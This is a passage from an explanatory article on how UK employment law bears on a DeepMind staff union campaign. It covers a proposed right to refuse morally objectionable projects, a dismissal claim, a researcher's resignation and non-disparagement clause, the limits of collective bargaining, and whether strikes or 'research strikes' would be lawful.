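One objection is that the right could be unfair to colleagues. If some people decline a task, others have to do it, and these may be the people who feel least able to object, such as staff whose visas depend on their jobs. Hospitals manage the same problem by planning rotas around staff who don't perform abortions. At DeepMind, it isn't unfair to ask someone with no moral objection to a project to work on it, provided the workload is reasonable. The concern about visas is harder to answer. The right would have to be as safe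 for a junior researcher from abroad to use as for a famous researcher, which is a good reason to put it in a collective agreement.

Refusals could also disrupt planning, particularly if a specialist withdrew a week before a launch. A notice period would prevent much of this disruption. Shop workers in England and Wales can opt out of Sunday work for any reason by giving three months' notice. DeepMind could agree a shorter period, with an exception for emergencies such as repairing a security flaw. The right to refuse in the Abortion Act has a similar exception for saving a life.

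Google would have to weigh this disruption against the effect of resignations. Employees also told Steinhorn that DeepMind's human resources team worries a great deal about losing researchers, who are hard to replace. The company may therefore prefer to let researchers decline one project rather than have them resign.

The most serious objection, that staff would gain a veto over customers, is generally wrong. If 60 people in an office of 1,200 refused a project, Google would still have 1,140 to choose from. Staff would have a veto only if the work depended on a few specialists, as with the air gap, and those specialists can already stop work by resigning. Under the broad reading, however, hundreds of employees could demand other work because Gemini has military customers. Google would be right to regard that as something close to a strike, and the law treats collective refusal separately.

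The campaign would also have to accept refusals it dislikes. A right based on personal morality would protect an engineer who refused to help an abortion clinic, or one who thought Google should do more for the Israeli army and refused to work on a tool to monitor the army's conduct. The unions would probably want to exclude refusals such as Ladele's that discriminate against particular groups, but then the standard would no longer be purely personal.

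### The tribunal claim over a dismissal in 2025

A former DeepMind engineer is testing some of the existing protections in an employment tribunal, though the case concerns protest rather than refusal to do a task. According to *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), a statement by Foxglove, the campaign group supporting the claim, the engineer used internal forums, emails and flyers to question Google's services to the Israeli military and helped organise the petition against the deletion of the 2018 pledge.

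Foxglove says meetings with human resources staff gave the engineer the strong impression that Google discouraged any message criticising the change or linking Google UK to the war in Gaza. Google dismissed the engineer after they distributed more flyers and posters. Foxglove dates the dismissal to October 2025, while Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* dates it to September.

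The engineer, who remains anonymous, is claiming unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief, and mistreatment for whistleblowing. A DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the story "does not accurately reflect the facts", and that Google would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or debating constructively within its policies. The reference to policies suggests that Google may defend the dismissal by pointing to how the engineer protested.

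The engineer's belief claim relies on the conviction that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. That conviction should pass the *Grainger* tests, so the dispute is likely to be about why Google dismissed the engineer. If Google acted because of the belief or an ordinary expression of it, the engineer has a strong claim. If it acted because the engineer expressed the belief in an objectionable way, such as by repeatedly ignoring a reasonable rule about posters, the tribunal would ask whether dismissal was proportionate.

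The whistleblowing claim is more unusual. The engineer says the disclosures concerned Google's failure to meet a legal obligation to prevent genocide. The Genocide Convention places that duty on states and probably does not bind a company directly. The claim may still succeed, because a whistleblower can be wrong about the law as long as the belief was reasonable. The engineer must also show that the messages conveyed information, not just opinion, and reached somebody the law recognises, such as the employer. An email to a manager meets these requirements more clearly than a flyer does.

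No judgment had been reported by 5 December 2026. A win would strengthen employees' freedom to criticise Google's contracts at work, but it would not establish a right to refuse to work on those contracts.

### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori worked on the electricity grid, so she had no military project to refuse. She told Breese that she knew "nothing" about Project Nimbus when she joined DeepMind in May 2023, and became increasingly aware of it while on maternity leave.

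After returning in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues asking how their team could pursue "AI for good" without even discussing Nimbus. A senior manager turned down her request to raise it at a team meeting. She then posted links to news articles on internal channels. According to Liguori, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against "aggressive language".

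The Pentagon agreement of April 2026 finally led her to leave. She stopped working the next day, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She formally resigned on 20 October. The BBC and other outlets reported her criticisms, including her complaint to Steinhorn and others that the military contracts did not require enough human oversight of decisions to kill.

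The right to refuse work might have made little difference to her, because her project was already about as harmless as any at DeepMind. In her resignation letter she objected to the race to develop general-purpose AI, which she thought would do more harm than good in present circumstances. Only a change in what Google builds and sells could have met that objection. The same is true of Alex Turner, who writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, and that he could not stay in good conscience once it had. The right would do more for people who accept most of Google's work but object to a particular task.

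#### The lifelong non-disparagement clause

When Liguori went public, she also disclosed her employment contract. It contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, that would bind her for life. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different". She also told Steinhorn that, after some research, she had found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause. (OpenAI had used lifelong clauses in its exit agreements until 2024.)

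British law already limited what Google could do with the clause, because a contract term is void to the extent that it prevents a worker from making a disclosure protected by whistleblowing law. That protection covers information about wrongdoing, with strict extra conditions for taking it to the press. A former employee who only says that the company's military work is shameful is not protected. The clause therefore threatened the ordinary moral criticism that someone who resigns on grounds of conscience is likely to want to make.

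Current staff protested in early November. According to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish summary of a Washington Post report, one of them told the newspaper that dozens of people had recently discussed the contracts on an internal platform. The employee said some criticised the clause openly and others posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Besides their concern about military contracts, staff feared the clause could silence warnings about AI safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

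Google replied that it did not enforce such restrictions against former employees, and that contracts for new staff no longer extended them beyond employment. The protesters wanted the same change made to existing contracts. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) described this as still in dispute on 5 November. Breese reported that in the same week a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving.

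This was a real concession, and Liguori's disclosure did much to bring it about. But a promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than removing it. A former employee who relied on the executive's statement could probably use it as a defence if Google sued, but Google might also try to withdraw the promise for the future. According to Steinhorn, by 1 December the company was also looking to amend the older contracts. When OpenAI faced a similar outcry in 2024, it went further and wrote to former employees to release them from their agreements.

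## What bargaining and strikes can win under UK law

DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the company argues a union can legally negotiate only over "holiday pay and hours". This seems to be a slightly garbled version of the rule in Schedule A1, under which the CAC can make an employer bargain over "pay, hours and holidays" and nothing else. Google used almost the same phrase in May when it declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", as Alliance News reported.

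But the Schedule also lets the employer and the union agree on other subjects, before or after the CAC declares the union recognised, and bargaining then covers whatever they have chosen. Brightmine's *Statutory trade union recognition (2)*, a legal guide, accordingly describes the purposes of recognition under the Schedule as "(generally) limited". The law therefore allows DeepMind to discuss military contracts with the union, though nobody can force it to. The employees' summary is too brief to show whether the company has argued that the law forbids such a discussion or only that it does not require one.

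### What Google would have to discuss

Even on pay, hours and holidays, Google would have to negotiate but wouldn't have to agree. If the CAC had to impose a procedure, under its usual model the union would submit a written claim, the employer would answer in writing and both sides would meet. A court can order an employer to follow the procedure, but it can't order a pay rise.

The three subjects can be interpreted somewhat broadly. In 2017 the Court of Appeal ruled that the airline Jet2 had to negotiate with its pilots' union over rosters, which determine when pilots work. A union at DeepMind could similarly use "hours" to raise on-call duties or weekend work before the launch of a new model, but almost certainly not to raise the question of who buys the model.

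Employers must also give a recognised union the information it needs for bargaining. The unions could not use this to get the Pentagon agreement, because the duty covers only the subjects they bargain over and has an exception for national security.

Everything else depends on whether Google is willing to negotiate. The employee writing in ZNetwork wants to negotiate over how Google uses staff's work and over its recent military contracts, and hopes that agreements will "help to shape a new legal framework". Shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British company that did about half its business with the military, tried something similar in 1976. They responded to threatened job cuts with a plan for some 150 civilian products, including kidney machines and heat pumps. The company refused to negotiate over the plan because it regarded the choice of products as a matter for management, and an employer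 could refuse for the same reason today.

### Jobs and automation

The campaign's most conventional demand has had the least publicity. Weatherbed reports that staff want negotiations over uses of AI that "materially affect our roles, workloads, or job security". This concerns Google's use of AI in its own offices, whoever its customers are. Staff are not demanding a specific result from the negotiations.

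An engineer's role changes if she used to write code and now spends her day checking code written by AI agents. Her workload changes if Google expects her to use the agents to do what a team of four did before. Her job security changes if Google then dismisses the other three. The word "materially" would presumably exclude minor tools, such as one that drafts emails.

An agreement might require Google to consult the union before it introduces such systems, to retrain the people affected, or to avoid compulsory redundancies for a few years. Hollywood's screenwriters won similar terms in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months. Under their agreement, a studio can't require a writer to use AI software, and must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

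British law already gives a recognised union a limited right to be consulted about job cuts. An employer that proposes at least 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days must consult the union about ways to avoid them, starting at least 30 days before the first dismissal. Where there is no recognised union, it must consult representatives elected by the staff. If coding agents let DeepMind cut a London team from 60 people to 35, it would have to consult over the 25 dismissals. It would have no such duty if it dismissed only 15 people, or if it waited for 25 to resign and didn't replace them. The consultation also comes late, when the employer has already decided that it probably needs fewer people. The campaign's demand would bring the discussion forward to when Google chose the tools.

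Staff could get some of this without a union. Under regulations from 2004, 2% of a company's employees (and at least 15 people) can ask it to set up arrangements to inform and consult staff. If the two sides can't agree on the details, default rules entitle elected representatives to be told about the business's likely development and consulted on major changes in how people work. That would be a useful fallback if the unions lost their ballot, though it wouldn't give staff the power to bargain.

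### Terms of employment and company policy

In Britain a collective agreement is not normally legally binding between the union and the employer unless they state in writing that it is. It gets most of its legal force when its terms become part of each employee's contract, as pay rates do, but only suitable terms can become part of a contract. In 2004 the Court of Appeal ruled that a promise of no compulsory redundancies in a collective agreement at the carmaker MG Rover was an aspiration, so an employee who lost her job could not enforce it.

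A job security clause therefore needs careful drafting, and the campaign's other demands vary in how well they fit into a contract. The table gives an example term for each.

| Demand | Could the CAC make Google negotiate over it? | A possible term of employment |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and automation | Only over effects on pay, hours and holidays | Google will not dismiss an employee because of automation before a stated date |
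| Right to refuse work | No | An employee may decline a project on moral grounds without penalty |
| Ethics body | No | An employee may refer a project to the body, and need not work on it until the body replies |
| Pledge on weapons and surveillance | No | No employee has to work on weapons or surveillance tools |
| End to Israeli and US military use | No | No employee has to work on projects for these customers |

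A right to refuse work falls easily within the scope of bargaining and strikes under UK law because it changes what an employee must do. If an engineer's contract included this right, she could decline a project without breaking the contract, and could sue if Google punished her for it.

The terms for the pledge and the military customers deliver much less than the campaign is asking for. They would protect staff from having to do the work, but Google could give it to somebody else and keep selling. A collective agreement could still include a promise that Google itself would not make weapons, but the promise would not be legally binding unless Google accepted a clause making it so, which it almost certainly wouldn't.

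The ethics body falls in between, because a contract can give employees the right to use it but can't easily settle who sits on it or whether it can stop a sale.

### When a strike is protected

Strikers normally break their employment contracts, and the employer could sue a union that calls a strike for inducing them to do so. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* protects the union if it acts "in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute" and follows the rules on ballots and notice. Without that protection, an employer can often get a court order against a strike within days. It can also claim damages, up to £1 million from a union as large as the CWU or Unite.

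Section 244 of the Act defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to subjects on a list:

- terms and conditions of employment, or physical working conditions
- hiring, dismissal and suspension
- the allocation of work
- discipline
- union membership
- facilities for union officials
- procedures for negotiating over any of these subjects, including recognition

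The list does not include an employer's choice of customers, but it does include recognition, so the CWU and Unite could ballot their members now for a strike over Google's refusal to recognise them. There is no sign that they plan to, and it would make little sense while the CAC is considering their application.

A union must ballot every member it intends to call out on strike, and nobody else. It has to notify the employer at least a week before the ballot opens, and voting is by post. As the law stood in July 2026, at least half of those entitled to vote had to take part, and a majority of the voters had to vote yes. The Employment Rights Act 2025 abolishes the turnout rule from a date that ministers choose. Because only members vote, the unions could lawfully call a strike even if only a minority of the staff supported it. If a union had 300 members to call out and 150 of them voted,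 76 yes votes would be enough.

The union then has to give the employer ten days' notice of the strike, stating the number of people involved, their job categories and their workplaces. It doesn't have to name anyone, which would matter at DeepMind, though strikers can't stay anonymous for long. A successful ballot is valid for 12 months.

Dismissing someone for taking part in a protected strike is automatically unfair. But this protection depends on the union's own, so strikers would lose it if a court later decided that the strike was not about a trade dispute. DeepMind engineers' protection from dismissal could therefore depend on how their union words its demands.

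### Moral objections in the courts

The case closest to DeepMind's is *BBC v Hearn*. In May 1977 the Association of Broadcasting Staff, a union at the BBC, threatened to block the satellite broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute and granted the BBC an injunction. The union was trying to dictate where the BBC sent its programmes and had not asked for any change to its members' terms.

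Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union could instead have asked the BBC for a contract term under which staff did not have to take part in broadcasts to South Africa. If the BBC had refused, the disagreement might have become a trade dispute.

The demand that Google stop supplying the Israeli and US militaries closely resembles what the broadcasting union wanted. The demand for a right to refuse work on moral grounds is a broader version of the term Denning described. On this reasoning, the unions could not lawfully strike to end Project Nimbus, but they might be able to strike for a clause excusing their members from working on it.

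Later courts don't have to follow this suggestion, though, because the court did not need it to decide the case. In a 1982 case about a transport workers' federation that had demanded money from a shipowner, Lord Cross said that a union could not turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute by insisting that the employer write the union's demand into employment contracts. Parliament narrowed the definition of a trade dispute the same year. In 1977 a dispute needed only to be "connected with" a subject on the list, but now it has to relate wholly or mainly to one.

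#### Reading the union's letters

The Post Office Engineering Union, a predecessor of the CWU, soon lost a case under the stricter definition. In 1983 its members at British Telecom refused to connect Mercury, a new private competitor, to the network. The union argued that competition threatened their jobs. It was also campaigning against the government's plans to privatise British Telecom.

In *Mercury v Scott-Garner*, the Court of Appeal looked through documents and letters written for the union to find out what the dispute was really about. According to XpertHR's *Industrial action*, the court thought the union would probably fail to prove that the dispute arose from worry about job losses rather than from its political objections to government policy. The judges also thought it odd that a union worried about redundancies had made so little use of its job security agreement with the company.

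Google's lawyers would surely read the campaign's publications in the same way. The Communication Workers Union's press statement of 5 May would help them a great deal, because it calls for an end to use by Israel and the US military, attacks "military-industrial contracts" and doesn't mention jobs. Its release of 20 May is safer for the union, because it demands a right of moral refusal and an ethics body. The unions' November email to staff, in which they asked for a say in how Google develops and deploys AI, could support either side.

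#### Workloads and unwanted pupils

In 1993 the NASUWT, a teachers' union, won a court case over its boycott of the tests that accompanied the new national curriculum. Wandsworth council argued that the boycott was a protest against education policy. The Court of Appeal accepted that many teachers disliked the policy, but decided that the dispute was mainly about the extra work. A union can therefore have political opinions about the subject of a strike, as long as the strike is mainly about its members' jobs.

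*P v NASUWT*, which the House of Lords decided in 2003, is more helpful still. Teachers had voted to refuse to teach a disruptive pupil who returned to school after the governors overturned his exclusion. The Lords read "terms and conditions" broadly enough to cover a dispute over whether teachers had to obey an instruction to teach a particular child. They rejected the argument by the pupil's lawyers that the dispute had nothing to do with terms and conditions because the teachers' contracts were not in question.

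If a manager told DeepMind engineers to adapt Gemini for an army's drone footage, a dispute over whether they had to do it would look a lot like the teachers' case. The teachers were worried about their own classrooms, whereas the engineers would be worried about people in another country. But section 244 concerns the subject of a dispute, so wanting a term of employment for moral reasons should not disqualify the dispute, provided that the term is what the workers really want.

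The Act also covers disputes over events abroad, but only if the outcome is likely to affect the people taking action in the UK in one of the ways on the list. Engineers whom Google had assigned to the Pentagon's version of Gemini could probably meet that condition, but a colleague who forecasts storms could not.

A strike for a right to refuse work would probably be lawful if the unions had asked for a specific clause and Google had turned it down. A strike over redundancies caused by automation would be legally safer, because dismissal is on the statutory list of subjects for a trade dispute. A strike to restore the weapons pledge or end the military contracts would very probably be unlawful. Calling one strike over all the demands would be a serious risk for the unions, because a court would ask what the strike was mainly about and would find most of the evidence in the unions' press releases.

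### Research strikes

In the "research strikes" that the CWU mentioned on 5 May, staff would stop doing work that they expect to improve core products such as Gemini significantly, according to Computer Weekly. They would still come to work and do other things. There were no reports of a research strike by 5 December 2026. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union drive before she resigned, told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

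A court would probably class this as industrial action short of a strike, because the staff would keep doing some of their work. The ballot paper has to ask about such action separately, so a vote for a strike alone would not cover it.

Staff could also lose their pay. In a 1989 case, a housing officer in the London borough of Tower Hamlets had spent several weeks doing all his normal work except answering councillors' enquiries. The council had warned that it would not pay for partial work. When the dispute ended, he cleared the backlog in about three hours, but the Court of Appeal ruled that the council owed him nothing for the whole period. Google could give its researchers the same warning.

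The scope of the action would also be hard to define. It would plainly cover developing a new training method that makes Gemini better at reasoning, but not fixing a spelling mistake in its menus. Most research falls between the two, and often nobody knows until an experiment is over whether it will improve a product.

#### Holding back in secret

Researchers could also quietly withhold ideas. A manager can't easily tell whether someone is doing this or has run out of ideas, so it is tempting for people who are afraid to protest openly, but it is also much riskier legally.

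Employees' duty to serve their employer faithfully covers work they do at their own discretion. In *British Telecommunications v Ticehurst* (1992), a manager had joined a "withdrawal of goodwill", in which staff did only what their contracts strictly required. The Court of Appeal held that she would be breaking her contract if she used her discretion to disrupt the business. Researchers use discretion in much of their work, so the ruling applies fairly well to research strikes.

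The unions could not lawfully organise secret action, because they would have to give Google ten days' notice. If members organised it themselves, it would be unofficial, and an employee dismissed while taking part could not normally claim unfair dismissal, though there are narrow exceptions, including one for whistleblowing. A researcher acting alone would keep the right to claim, but would probably lose if she had lied about her work, for instance by reporting that a successful experiment had failed.

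Covert action would also put little pressure on Google. If the company doesn't know that staff are withholding effort, it has no reason to offer them anything.

#### The engines at East Kilbride

In 1974, workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to service engines from the Chilean air force's fighter jets in protest against the military coup in Chile. The engines stayed at the factory for four years. The workers refused openly, everyone knew which engines were Chile's, and no other customer had to wait.

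The Pentagon uses the same Gemini model as hospitals, schools and businesses, so if researchers stopped improving it, all of them would get a slightly worse model than they might have had. Researchers could instead refuse only the work that Google does for a particular military customer, but few of them seem to do any. A research strike would therefore work mainly by costing Google money, and the company would decide whether the contracts were worth that cost.

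### How much leverage the staff have

Steinhorn's interviewees, Liguori and two current employees who support the union, all believed that DeepMind's London researchers had unusual leverage. They thought the company hadn't laid anyone off in years because it feared losing researchers. They also thought that AI was changing too fast for newcomers to catch up. Given who was interviewed, this is the optimistic view.

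Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had bound some British staff to non-compete clauses that kept them from joining a rival for up to a year, while it continued to pay them. A company does that only for people whose knowledge is very valuable. The arrangement also suggests that Google can do without an individual's work for a year and is more afraid of a competitor getting it. If so, a few well-known researchers leaving for OpenAI or Anthropic might worry the company more than a short strike would.

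However, Nolan reported that some Google employees think layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened their position since the protests over Project Maven. The dismissals after the 2024 sit-ins also suggest that their position is weaker.

These accounts are compatible, because DeepMind's researchers are better protected than most of Google's workforce. But that protection has so far done more to improve their employment terms than to change Google's contracts with customers. Radar Digital reported that within weeks of Liguori's disclosure, Google had relaxed the lifelong ban on criticism for new staff, which was a very small concession. Five years of protest have not changed Project Nimbus, where Google would have to give up far more. Researchers may be able to win a right to refuse work, which would have little effect on the company as long as few people use it, without coming close to ending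 a military contract.

Liguori argued that Google, like its rivals, could not withstand a strike because systems such as Gemini need "continuous maintenance". This applies more to the engineers who keep the service running than to researchers. If DeepMind's London researchers stopped work for a month, Gemini would still answer questions. Google would lose a month of their improvements, which would hurt it because competitors release new models every few months, but customers might never notice. The loss would also depend on how many people joined the strike, and the unions have not published their membership.

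Staff may also lose leverage as AI takes over more of the research. Employees told Steinhorn that they wanted to organise now, before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too. The demand on jobs is therefore more closely connected to the demands on weapons than the campaign's publicity suggests, because researchers whom Google can replace with software have much less power to object to how Google uses that software.

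### A London agreement and contracts signed elsewhere

A British collective agreement would cover staff at the London office. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices in North America and continental Europe, and Google negotiates with the Pentagon and the Israeli government through other parts of the company.

A trade dispute has to be between workers and their own employer, and British courts treat companies in the same group as separate employers. The House of Lords did so in 1984, in a case about journalists at the Dimbleby newspapers who refused to supply copy to a printing firm because of a dispute with its sister company. If one Google company employs the London researchers and another signed the Pentagon agreement, Google could argue that the researchers have no dispute with their employer over the agreement. For the same reason, the unions could not lawfully call a sympathy strike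 at a different Google company.

American employees who joined a research strike would not have British legal protection either. Under American labour law, workers who refuse part of their job while drawing full pay can generally be dismissed. A worldwide research strike, which the CWU said staff were considering, would therefore expose many participants to risks that a properly balloted strike in London would avoid.

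Google could also respond to a right of refusal in London by moving military work to California. This would respect the London staff's contracts while still supplying Gemini to the armed forces. If the move threatened London jobs, the unions could lawfully strike over the redundancies, but they would then be striking to keep work in London rather than to stop Google's military work.

An agreement could still have some effect beyond London if Google promised in it to tell researchers when it planned to adapt their work for a military customer, wherever the adaptation took place. The researchers could not veto the plan, but they would know about it in time to object or leave.
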